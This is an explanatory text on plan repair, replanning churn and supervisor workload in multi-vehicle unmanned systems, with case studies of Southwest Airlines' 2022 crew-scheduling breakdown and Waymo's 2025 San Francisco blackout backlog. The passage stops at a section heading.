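When a plan stops working, the planner can discard it and solve the whole problem again, or it can repair the plan by changing as little as possible. Suppose three vehicles share twelve tasks, and one of them no longer has enough fuel for its last task. A repair gives that task to another vehicle and leaves the other eleven alone. Full replanning might move five tasks and raise the score from 93 to 95. Those two points may not justify the change if crews have already loaded equipment for the old plan, or if someone has spent half an hour checking it.

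Plan stability is the similarity between the old plan and the new one. A simple way to measure it is to count the assignments that appear in only one of the two plans. The repair removes one assignment and adds one, so the count is 2. Moving five tasks gives a count of 10.

*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared plan repair with replanning for cases where the world differs from what the plan assumed or the goals change. The repair method, built on an existing planner called LPG, adapted the old plan to the new situation. In the experiments, repair produced more stable plans than replanning, and could also produce them more efficiently.

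Predictably, a method that starts from the old plan ends up closer to it. The gain in efficiency is more informative because theory does not guarantee one. In the worst case, adapting a plan takes as much computation as making a new one, since working out which parts to keep can be as hard as the original problem. The experiments suggest that many practical disruptions are milder than the worst case and leave much of the old plan usable.

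A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a large task, such as delivering supplies to a village, into smaller ones, such as loading a truck, driving there and unloading. If a bridge collapses, the planner can repair the plan by replacing the driving part and keeping the rest. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines three algorithms for repairing such plans, including how they revisit earlier decisions. Chronological backtracking undoes the latest decision first, then the one before it, and so on. Backjumping goes straight to an earlier decision that may have caused the failure. If the truck chosen ten decisions ago is too heavy for the only remaining bridge, backjumping avoids trying alternatives to the nine decisions made since.

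A repaired plan can also preserve choices that no longer make sense. If a boat took the long way round an island because of fog, and the planner later adds a new target to its route, a minimal repair keeps the detour even if the fog has lifted, whereas full replanning would remove it. After several repairs, a plan may contain many such outdated choices. One solution is to repair the plan immediately, so the vehicles have a workable plan, and run a full replan in the background for comparison.

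### Churn

A planner that replans too readily can cause churn, repeated changes of plan that do more harm than good. For example, suppose a drone can fly to one of two targets, with true values of 10 and 9.5. At every update, the planner receives a new estimate of each value, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The less valuable target will look better in 36% of updates. The target that looks better will change from one update to the next 46% of the time, so the drone will keep turning around even though nothing in the world has changed.

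Bertuccelli and colleagues describe this as a plan that follows the sensor noise. They simulated two aircraft and three targets, with random errors in the targets' values. In one run without a remedy, an aircraft kept switching among all three targets and settled on the wrong one. In another, an aircraft was first assigned to visit all three targets, then only the third, then the first and second.

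Their remedy adds a bonus, Δ (delta), to the value of each task that a vehicle already has. The planner then maximises

score(plan) + Δ · (number of assignments kept)

*A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem* (Alighanbari and How, 2008) describes an earlier method that subtracts a penalty for each change instead of adding a bonus for each task kept. If every plan assigns N tasks, the number kept is N minus the number changed, so the formula equals the score plus Δ · N, minus Δ for each change. Δ · N is the same for every plan, so both methods rank the plans identically. The bonus is easier to add to the auction because each vehicle can include it in its own bids.

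With a bonus of 2, the drone in the example above changes course in about 6% of updates instead of 46%. It also heads for the less valuable target 21% of the time instead of 36%, because it leaves the better one only when the errors are large.

In Bertuccelli and colleagues' simulations, the bonus stopped most of the switching after the first few steps. The aircraft that had settled on the wrong target now went to the right one, and in the second example the team reached the best division of tasks by the fourth step. These were individual runs of a very small problem that the researchers chose because it was easy to illustrate, and they called the results preliminary. The runs show that the bonus can improve a plan as well as stabilize it, but not how much it would help a larger team on average.

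The bonus can also make the planner miss real improvements. If a new target worth 11.5 appears while the drone is flying to one worth 10, a planner with exact scores and a bonus of 2 keeps the original target and misses a gain of 1.5. A good value for Δ therefore depends on how noisy the scores are. Bertuccelli and colleagues adjusted it according to how the plan had been changing, instead of fixing it in advance.

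A minimum gain, such as the 5% or 10% margin in OPS-USERS, is simpler than a bonus for each assignment, but it stays the same whether the new plan moves one task or all of them. With a bonus, the required gain grows as more tasks move. A margin for the whole plan can also block urgent local changes. In a mission with a total score of 1,000, a 5% margin would block a change worth 40 points, even if it rescued one vehicle's most important task.

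Designers can also freeze part of the plan, for example every task due to start within two minutes. This prevents last-minute reversals while still letting the planner improve later tasks. The freeze needs an exception for tasks that have become impossible, or a vehicle might set off for a runway that has just closed.

Averaging several measurements before replanning reduces the noise itself. The average of four independent readings has half the error of one, but the planner must wait for all four, and a real change takes longer to show up in the average. All these remedies make the planner respond somewhat more slowly but keep its plans steadier, which also matters to the people who have to follow the changes.

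Alighanbari and How combined their penalty with robust optimisation. The robust part chooses assignments that still work well if the targets are worth less than expected, and the penalty keeps the planner from reacting to every new measurement. In simulations, the combination improved the worst-case results while limiting churn. This makes sense because a plan that already allows for a range of values is less likely to need changing when an estimate moves within that range.

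### Events and goals outside the model

The designers of a robust plan choose what it protects against, but its slack sometimes helps in other situations too. The aircraft with 23 tasks has eight minutes of spare fuel for short delays. It could also use that fuel to wait for another aircraft to clear the runway, even if nobody had anticipated that. But the spare fuel would not help if the aircraft's only landing site had flooded.

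Replanning can also handle an unforeseen event if the effects appear in the data. A boat with weed around its propeller still reports its position, so the planner can detect that the boat is slow and give some of its tasks to another vehicle, even though it has no model of weed. But the position and speed of the rotorcraft with the failed camera look normal, so every new plan will still rely on the false search map.

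Both methods can fail in a similar way when goals change. In the air ambulance example, the right value of *w*, the weight on turbulence, rose from 1 to 3. A robust planner could have prepared for this if the designers had expected *w* to lie between 1 and 3. Over that range, route A's total runs from 68 to 84 and route B's from 72 to 76, so B has the better worst case. But no range of values for *w* would have covered an order to land at a different hospital. Fox and colleagues' method can adapt a plan to such a goal, but only after someone has given the planner the goal in a form it can use.

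## How managing a planner adds to the supervisor's workload

When a mission's goals change, someone has to enter the new ones, and a supervisor can't identify targets while doing that. Replanning also takes time from the supervisor's other tasks. The planner may compute a new plan in a second, but a person needs much longer to decide whether to use it.

### From a failed plan to the supervisor's time

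Suppose a supervisor in OPS-USERS, the MIT simulation with four unmanned vehicles, is labelling a new target when orders arrive to track every known boat closely. The planner's formula still favours searching the map. Getting to a suitable plan takes several steps:

1. Notice the mismatch. The supervisor has to read the message and realise that the current plan doesn't fit it. No alert sounds, because the plan's score hasn't changed.
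2. Understand the proposal. The supervisor opens the comparison tool and works out what the planner's latest plan would do, and why it leaves out two of the boats.
3. Compare it with the current plan. The proposal may track more boats but abandon a search that is nearly complete.
4. Try changes. The supervisor drags in a tracking task for one of the missing boats. If the task pops back out, the supervisor tries the other boat.
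5. Decide whether to accept the new plan or keep the old one.
6. Return to the interrupted task. The new target still needs a label, and the supervisor has to remember what the camera image showed.

The software can time everything that happens in the comparison tool, but not the moment when the supervisor notices the problem or the effort of picking up an old task. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call the latter cognitive reorientation, the time a person needs to rebuild a mental picture of a problem after working on something else. Their software tracked cursor movements, which showed when someone was working on a particular aircraft but not when that person had finished reorienting, so they could not say how much of the total delay reorientation caused.

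In many reviews, supervisors skip the fourth step, trying a "what if" change to the planner's proposal. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) analysed 60 missions by 30 people in OPS-USERS. Supervisors tried a "what if" change with 17% of the planner's proposals at the start of a mission and with about a third after five minutes.

### Prompted and self-started work

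In OPS-USERS, a pop-up window or a sound prompts the supervisor to label targets, approve attacks and answer chat messages. The supervisor starts other tasks without being asked, such as drawing a search area or looking for a better plan.

Replanning can begin when the "replan" button flashes or when the supervisor suspects that the plan needs work. Designers can reduce the first kind by making the button flash less often, but this has no direct effect on the second kind, which depends on how well the plan fits the mission and how much the supervisor trusts it.

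Clare measured the two sources of work separately, counting all replanning as self-started because the missions had no fixed schedule of prompts. On average, supervisors were busy about 60% of the time at the start of a mission and 30% by the end. Labelling targets, approving attacks and using the chat took up roughly 30% of the time at first, so about half of the early workload came from search tasks and replanning that the supervisors chose to do.

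The prompted work declined steadily as fewer targets remained to be found and fewer messages arrived. It rose briefly after minute ten, when new orders allowed attacks on hostile targets. A change of goals can thus create prompted tasks while also making the current plan less suitable.

### An illustrative calculation of utilisation

If plan reviews come at regular intervals, utilisation (the busy share of the mission) is

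utilisation = share of time on other tasks + (length of a review ÷ time between reviews)

As an illustration, suppose that each review takes 12 seconds and other tasks fill 35% of a twenty-minute mission. The supervisor reviews a plan at every prompt and at no other time:

| Time between prompts | Reviews in the mission | Time spent on reviews | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40 | 40% | 75% |
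| 45 seconds | about 27 | 27% | 62% |
| 120 seconds | 10 | 10% | 45% |

Utilisation rises quickly as reviews get slower. If each review takes 16 seconds, prompts every 45 seconds bring utilisation to 71%. Reviews that the supervisor starts also add to utilisation. A supervisor who ignores the prompts and replans every 30 seconds has a utilisation of 75%, whatever prompt interval the designers chose.

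A supervisor with a utilisation of 75% still has a quarter of the mission free, but urgent tasks don't wait for the free moments. A target that appears at a random time will find this supervisor busy three times out of four. In the simplest queueing model, where tasks arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before a task gets attention is

wait = average task length × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

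When tasks average 12 seconds, the wait is about 10 seconds at 45% utilisation, 36 seconds at 75% and 108 seconds at 90%. Prompts at fixed intervals arrive more regularly than in this model, so the real waits would probably be shorter, but they would still grow much faster than utilisation.

### The 70% level

Researchers in this field often treat 70% utilisation as the point above which performance starts to fall. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse above it, and Clare cites four works published between 1978 and 2009. These citations are not fully independent, since one of the four is by Cummings, who supervised Clare's thesis, and another is by one of Cummings's co-authors.

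Performance is likely to fall somewhere in this region, because waiting times rise steeply and a busy supervisor has little time to look for problems that haven't triggered an alert. But neither reason implies a threshold at exactly 70%. In the queueing model, the wait grows smoothly, with no jump at 70%.

The level also depends on what researchers count as busy time. Utilisation counts a second spent clicking "approve" the same as a second spent working out why a plan leaves out a target, and treats monitoring as effortless. Clare calls both assumptions "dubious", though he finds the measure useful for tracking changes in workload over time. A supervisor closely watching four camera feeds might reach the limit at 50%, while someone with simple, familiar tasks might cope with 80%.

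Clare's own missions provide little direct evidence on this point because average utilisation stayed at or below about 60%. The 70% figure works best as a warning level for designers. A system that puts its supervisors above 70% in normal operation leaves them little room for an emergency, but a system just below that level isn't necessarily safe.

### What happened when prompts came faster

The intervals in the illustration come from an experiment in which Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) prompted supervisors to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds and compared their workload and performance (*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*). Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) give further details of the set-up and results in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*.

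The planner could produce new schedules within seconds, but to control the supervisors' workload, the researchers held back the "replan" alert until a set interval had passed. Supervisors could still open the comparison tool between alerts.

More frequent prompts to review new plans raised workload and made the whole system perform worse, even though they gave supervisors more chances to improve the mission. The vehicles kept working on the last approved plan until the supervisor reviewed a new one, so a late review did relatively little harm. The result might be different in a system where vehicles stand idle until someone approves their next task.

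Reviews probably took time from other work. Suppose the planner prompts the supervisor 40 times in a mission, each review takes 12 seconds, and only eight of the new plans are actually better. The supervisor then spends eight minutes on reviews, or one minute per improvement. The optimizer's curse can make this worse by triggering prompts for plans that are no better. A bonus for keeping existing assignments could save the supervisor time as well as reduce churn.

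Clare and colleagues report that at least a third of supervisors ignored the prompts to replan at set intervals, and that supervisors generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before replanning. In surveys after each trial, about 35% of participants said they were frustrated with the planner. Participants who worked with the planner performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored its requests.

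Cummings and colleagues describe the problem as disagreement between person and planner about when to consider a new plan. Supervisors who ignored the planner's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Those who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. People with video game experience tended to work with the planner more, and performed better.

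The evidence about the prompting rate is stronger than the evidence about following prompts. The researchers set the rate, so they could directly compare performance under different rates. But the supervisors chose whether to follow the prompts, and those who did may have been more skilled or more comfortable with the software. Some who didn't may have ignored prompts because they were already overloaded. Requiring everyone to follow the prompts would therefore not necessarily make the weaker supervisors perform as well as the stronger ones.

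### How many vehicles one person can handle

Designers want one person to supervise many vehicles, so they need to know how interventions limit that number. The usual starting point is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can control effectively. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and IT is how long the person needs to bring performance back up.

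fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a vehicle can run alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle six such vehicles. While the supervisor helps one, the other five run alone. This works only if the vehicles need help one after another and the supervisor notices each need immediately.

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

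Part of WT comes from queueing, when one vehicle needs help while the supervisor is busy with another. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when a vehicle needs help and the supervisor hasn't realised it. WT excludes the time a vehicle waits while the supervisor works on its problem, because the formula already includes that time in IT. If each vehicle in the example waits 90 seconds on average, fan-out falls from six to three.

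More frequent interventions reduce the number further. If bad weather makes the plans fail twice as often, neglect time drops to 150 seconds, and fan-out is 3.5 without waiting and 2 with a 90-second wait. The wait would probably grow too, because the vehicles would more often need help at the same time.

The formula doesn't count the time spent reviewing the whole team's plan, since that work isn't tied to any one vehicle. A simple correction is to subtract that time first. If reviews take 40% of the supervisor's time, 60% remains for individual vehicles, and the limit falls from six vehicles to 3.6. If reviews take 10%, the limit is 5.4.

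To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulation in which each of 12 people supervised four similar aircraft on an attack mission. The aircraft started with complete plans, and the participants had to deal with unexpected events. Everyone completed one session with seven such events and one with 13. The participants worked with one of four displays:

- a table of times and targets;
- a timeline with the same information;
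- a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds.

Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working on a problem and 35 seconds for queueing. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the predicted number of vehicles by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even with the software that fired by itself, because supervisors still overlooked problems it did not handle.

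The suggestions on the third display made the supervisors' work harder. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell explain that each suggestion solved one scheduling conflict in isolation, so following it could create another later. Participants could also ask to move a target's deadline, and were more likely to get approval if they asked early. They became fixated on perfecting the schedule, and in the busier session they spent as much time with aircraft waiting in the queue as participants who had only the table.

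Only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the results apply elsewhere. They inferred lost situation awareness from inactivity, so someone who had noticed a problem but was still thinking about it could look unaware. They also ran the missions several times faster than real time, which shortened the time before an aircraft needed attention without making people think any faster, so fan-out in a real mission of this kind could be higher. They present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person can control.

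More recent work supports part of their criticism. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that existing fan-out models are often inaccurate and too optimistic because their variables mix up what a robot can do with how a person behaves. For example, a supervisor may check a vehicle every two minutes because it needs help that often, or because the supervisor is nervous. The measured neglect time would be short in both cases, but only the first is a reason to improve the vehicle.

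Perkins also objects that the older models cover only one person interacting with one robot at a time. In OPS-USERS, a single approval can change the tasks of all four vehicles. Both objections also seem to apply to Cummings and Mitchell's version, since it keeps the same two basic quantities and adds waiting time. Neither objection directly affects the 70% level or the results about prompts.

### How trust and workload affect each other

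Fan-out and utilisation describe averages, but a supervisor's behaviour changes during a mission. Clare built a computer model of these changes for OPS-USERS. The model, called the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model, contains three feedback loops.

In the trust loop, the supervisor compares how fast the vehicles are searching the map with how fast they should be:

performance gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) ÷ expected rate

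If the supervisor expects five map cells per second and perceives four, the gap is 20%. A larger gap lowers trust in the planner, so the supervisor creates more search tasks and replans more often. This raises the search rate and closes the gap. These changes take time because the supervisor is slow to notice a drop and to adjust trust.

The expectations loop can close the gap between expected and actual performance even if performance doesn't improve. If the vehicles' search rate stays at four, the supervisor gradually comes to expect four, so trust recovers and the supervisor intervenes less.

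In the overload loop, interventions take up so much of the supervisor's time that they become less useful. Suppose prompted tasks take 30% of the supervisor's time, and each search task takes five seconds to create and leads to one 12-second review. Two search tasks every two minutes bring utilisation to 58%, three to 73% and four to 87%. In Clare's model, the benefit of interventions falls rapidly above 70% utilisation and reaches zero at 100%. The search then slows, and the supervisor trusts the planner less and intervenes even more, which adds to the overload.

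The model calculates the search rate as

search rate = (A + H) · share of the map not yet searched

*A* is the vehicles' own contribution, which Clare set at 2.9 cells per second based on a mission in which the supervisor approved every plan and never intervened in the search. *H* is the amount the supervisor adds or takes away. Clare estimated *H* at −0.5 for the missions with the poorest coverage of the map and 2 for those with the best. Supervisors created an average of 2.4 search tasks every two minutes in the poorest-coverage missions and 4.4 in the best-coverage missions.

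The best group also replanned more often, but it spent less time evaluating plans, and its utilisation was not significantly different from that of the poorest group. In the earlier illustration, cutting each review from 12 seconds to 8 would lower the utilisation of a supervisor who answers prompts every 30 seconds from 75% to 62%. More interventions can therefore help, despite the 2010 result, as long as each one is short and the supervisor isn't already overloaded.

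The data behind the model leave room for other explanations. Clare had no direct measure of trust in these missions, so he used the supervisors' ratings of their satisfaction with the planner's plans. He also estimated the benefit of search tasks from groups selected by how much of the map they covered, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to their results. When he instead grouped the missions by the number of targets found, he saw no significant differences in what the supervisors did.

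The model multiplies the effect of the search tasks by a factor that shrinks to zero when the supervisor is overloaded, so a supervisor who is harming the search does less harm under overload. In practice, an overloaded person might make more mistakes. Clare left open whether the effect should become negative at very high workloads.

He then tested the model by trying to change people's trust before a mission. Frequent players of computer and video games were more likely to trust the planner too much. Among these players, those he primed to have lower initial trust performed 10% better than those he primed to have higher initial trust, and he reports that the model predicted this effect accurately. In the 2010 experiment, people with gaming experience had done better because they worked with the planner more. Both findings can be true if answering a planner's prompts improves performance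 but assuming that its plans need no improvement harms it.

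## Two disruptions that overloaded human staff

In the MIT experiments, each supervisor had four vehicles, and the researchers controlled how often the planner prompted the supervisor. Real operations have no such limit. At Southwest Airlines in December 2022 and at the robotaxi company Waymo three years later, a single event caused far more problems than staff could handle at once.

### Southwest's crews and the winter storm

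Southwest Airlines used separate programs to reroute aircraft and to restaff flights after a disruption, according to *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray's (2023) testimony to the US Senate as president of the airline's pilots' union. Baker rerouted the aircraft and their passengers, and SkySolver found pilots and flight attendants for flights that had lost their crews.

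Winter Storm Elliott reached Denver on 21 December. Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, but the weather was worse than forecast. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the same hearing that Southwest cancelled almost its whole schedule at Denver until the morning of the 23rd, and at Chicago Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. A quarter of its flight crews start and finish their trips at these two airports, generally working in three-day blocks. A crew that could not leave Denver on the first day therefore left flights in other cities uncovered on the second and third days.

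As the storm moved east, Southwest began canceling flights shortly before departure instead of in batches well ahead. Schedulers could not update the crews' assignments fast enough. Watterson testified that the software kept working but could not reassign crews without up-to-date schedules. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that he had given investors a similar explanation, saying that SkySolver was good at changing future schedules but could not record changes that had already happened.

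Suppose a crew is due to fly from Denver to Phoenix at noon and then from Phoenix to Oakland at four, and the airline cancels the noon flight at 11:30. Until someone records the cancellation, the four o'clock flight appears to have a crew, so the software doesn't look for another one. The crew members stuck in Denver appear busy, so the software doesn't assign them other work.

The records fall further behind as long as changes arrive faster than people can enter them. If 400 changes arrive each hour and the schedulers can enter 300, the backlog after ten hours is 1,000, and a new change waits 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is too late to save a flight due to leave in two hours, however fast the planner is. The airline may have to cancel that flight as well, which creates more changes to enter.

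Staff resorted to tracking crews by hand, and schedulers worked out assignments with pencil and paper. Murray describes jammed phone lines to the scheduling department and crews who waited on hold for hours. He also cites a 26 December message in which Watterson told employees that aircraft were available but the technology could not match crews to them.

That day, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights from the 27th to the 29th. This reduced the flow of new changes and gave staff time to reunite crews with aircraft. The airline returned to a full schedule on the 30th. Murray argues that the cut was crude and itself separated crews from their aircraft. He counts 517 flights that Southwest flew without passengers during the disruption, many of them on routes where it had cancelled the normal service.

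Southwest cancelled 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December, and Travel Weekly reports that more than 13,000 of these were from the 24th to the 29th, after the storm. The deliberate cut probably accounts for over half of the 13,000. Southwest Airlines' final review (2023) puts the reduced schedule at about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, a difference of roughly 7,500 over three days. Official totals are slightly higher and not quite consistent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), gives 16,900 cancelled flights. The underlying order, *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), gives almost the same number for flights that Southwest "cancelled or significantly delayed" up to 2 January.

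### What went wrong at Southwest

The $140 million penalty was for Southwest's treatment of passengers and does not establish why its crew planning failed. The department found that Southwest had failed to provide adequate telephone help, prompt notice of cancellations and prompt refunds. It separately investigated whether the flight schedule had been unrealistic, but closed that inquiry without a finding either way. Southwest agreed to the order as a settlement but denied breaking the law.

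Southwest's own review, which drew on an assessment by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, identified three root causes: too little winter equipment at key airports, late cancellations that forced staff to rely on slow manual work, and poor communication between teams. When senators questioned him, Watterson called winter operations the root cause but also said the crew software had "a particular fault", according to a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023).

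Murray blamed years of underinvestment in crew scheduling. His union had its own quarrels with management, but he had a good counterexample to the winter explanation. In October 2021, Southwest cancelled over 2,200 flights after thunderstorms in Florida left it unable to manage its crews, a problem that more de-icing trucks would not have prevented. A shortage of winter equipment can explain why the first flights stopped in 2022, but the crew backlog better explains why the disruption lasted until the 29th.

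SkySolver's problem was mainly an outdated estimate, one of the four causes of bad plans described earlier. Its records no longer showed where the crews were. Baker's problem seems to have been another of those causes, a missing factor. Murray says Baker took little account of crews, so its new routes could send an aircraft to an airport where nobody was available to fly it. Better crew records alone would not have fixed this problem.

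Murray also says that other airlines used SkySolver during the storm without trouble, so the tool alone is unlikely to have caused the collapse, though those airlines may have had far fewer late cancellations for it to handle. How Southwest cancelled flights probably mattered too, since cancelling in batches, well ahead of departure, would have given schedulers more time for each change.

Southwest had enough pilots but too few people to update the schedules. The airline says it was fully staffed, and Murray counts between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day who travelled as passengers instead of flying the planes. Murray says the airline had no schedulers on reserve. Southwest has since trained a group of employees who can join the scheduling team in extreme weather.

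The software's supplier also developed an upgrade to work through a backlog of broken crew schedules, and Southwest installed it in early 2023. Almost three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) excused the airline from paying the last $11 million of the penalty in cash because it had invested $112.4 million in its operations centre, partly in software for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed.

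The department believes the investment caused these results, but Southwest spent over $1 billion on its operations as a whole, so the effect of the new software is hard to isolate. The rankings also cover nine months of mostly ordinary flying, which is weak evidence of how the airline would cope if a storm closed two crew bases again.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it moves. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its operations, and that they had worked well in smaller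 power cuts.

This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections.

Waymo disclosed at the City Hall hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), which is about 36 for each worker. That can be enough staff when most cars need no help. But more than 800 of the cars were in the Bay Area, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. If only one in ten of those had requested help at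 once, there would have been more requests than workers.

City officials struggled to reach the company. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day.

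Afterwards, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. It did not say in its announcement how many requests the software update would prevent.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident, and the DMV said it was drafting standards for remote drivers. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because some had driven through construction zones, not because of the power cut (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).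 The ban shows that regulators saw another weakness in how the cars handle unusual roads.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings suggests that the cars could usually handle a dark traffic light. The rule for requesting confirmation was a bigger problem. If confirmation is worth a 30-second delay, a car should ask for it when the answer will take five seconds, but not when it will take five minutes. Waymo has not published its rule, but the backlog suggests that the cars kept asking when answers were slow. The rule was brittle in that it worked in small power cuts but failed in a large one. It was also a company policy, which Waymo had kept as its fleet grew. Waymo said afterwards that it was adjusting the checks to its current scale.

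A staff shortage cannot explain every stopped car. CBS News reports that cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, and more staff could not have answered a car with no connection. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its own account. It is impossible to say how much extra workers would have helped without knowing how many of the 63 cars were in the queue and how many were cut off.

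Experts disagreed about the remedy. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, wanted less human involvement. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. Missy Cummings, whose MIT research on supervisors appears in earlier sections, wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for catastrophic failures. Her proposal would help with the queue. Making the cars more independent would help with both the queue and the lost connections, provided the cars made good decisions alone.

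### When everyone needs help at once

A company can base its staffing on average demand if its vehicles need help for unrelated reasons. If 1,000 cars each need help 2% of the time, an average of 20 need it at once. When their needs are independent, a team of 35 is large enough more than 99.9% of the time.

Then a power cut makes 400 cars ask for help at the same time. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits five and a half minutes for a worker. Even if 400 cars needed help for one full hour each year, the yearly average would rise only from 20 to 20.04, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no reason to hire more workers.

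Requests are correlated when one car's need for help makes it more likely that another car needs help too. If every pair of cars has the same correlation ρ (rho), the number that need help at once has the variance

variance = n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cars and *p* the share of time that each needs help. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically strays from its average. The table shows it for two fleets with *p* at 2%:

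| Cars in the fleet | Average number needing help | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 (22% of average) | 14.7 (73%) |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 (7%) | 141 (70%) |

When cars need help independently of one another, total demand varies less relative to fleet size as the fleet grows, so the company needs fewer workers per car. A correlation of 0.01 between cars' needs removes nearly all of this advantage. The correlation may be close to zero on ordinary days, when managers collect the data they use to set staffing, and then rise sharply in a power cut or a storm, leaving a growing company with too few workers. The basic fan-out formula also ignores these surges.

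Delays also create more work. A stopped taxi blocks the cars behind it, and an unrecorded crew change can lead to another cancelled flight. A team that falls behind may therefore face more requests than the original event would have caused.

Staffing for the worst hour would be expensive. In the example, answering every car immediately would take 400 people instead of 35, and most of them would usually be idle. But requests with the same cause can sometimes be answered together. One worker who confirms that the power is out across a district could answer every car there, and Waymo's update similarly gives all its cars the same information about an outage. However, one error in this information could mislead many cars at once.

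Stranded flight crews can't share an answer in this way, because each needs a different assignment. To reassign them, an airline needs extra schedulers, better software or fewer flights to staff. Cutting flights works quickly but helps most before the backlog builds up. According to Watterson, the storm had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December, but Southwest did not decide on its large cut until the 26th. The airline has since added warning thresholds to its operations dashboard so managers can act before the schedulers are overwhelmed.

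## When supervisors improve a plan and when they accept a bad one

Extra supervisors are useful only if their decisions improve on what the software would have done without them. Testing this requires a comparison in which nobody corrects the planner. Clare and colleagues' mission with changing orders had no such comparison, but a related MIT experiment came close to having one.

### Guidance compared with obedience

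Cummings and colleagues drew on the 2010 experiment in which OPS-USERS prompted supervisors to review a plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each participant completed a ten-minute mission at each interval. The researchers used only the results of the nine participants, out of 31, who reviewed plans when prompted, and called them collaborators. The collaborators changed about 30% of the planner's proposals and could also draw new search areas on the map.

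Another person then played a perfectly obedient supervisor in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This person opened the comparison tool at every prompt, accepted each proposal, usually within half a second, and never drew a search area. The obedient supervisor still labelled targets and approved attacks, so the comparison measures the value of guiding the planner, not of having a person present.

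| Measure | Result with guidance, compared with obedience |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Keeping track of known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Supervisors' guidance helped with searching, where the planner is limited because it plans only four waypoints ahead. Tracking depends on quick calculations about when to return to each target, and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Supervisors could help with tracking only indirectly, by finding targets that the vehicles had lost. In attacks, the planner kept the armed aircraft close to each hostile target until the order to fire arrived, which left supervisors little to improve.

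The gain in area disappeared when the interval reached 120 seconds, because the obedient supervisor's results kept improving with longer intervals while the collaborators' results levelled off at 45 seconds. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because the vehicles search when they have no other task. New tracking and attack tasks reach them only after the supervisor approves a plan, so two minutes between plans left them more time to search.

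However, at that interval the collaborators still found over 20% more targets without searching significantly more ground. They seem to have chosen better places to search and known when to return to an area that a target might have entered since the last visit. Area searched would be a misleading measure of a supervisor's value here, even though the mission's orders were to search as much area as possible.

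### How far the result applies

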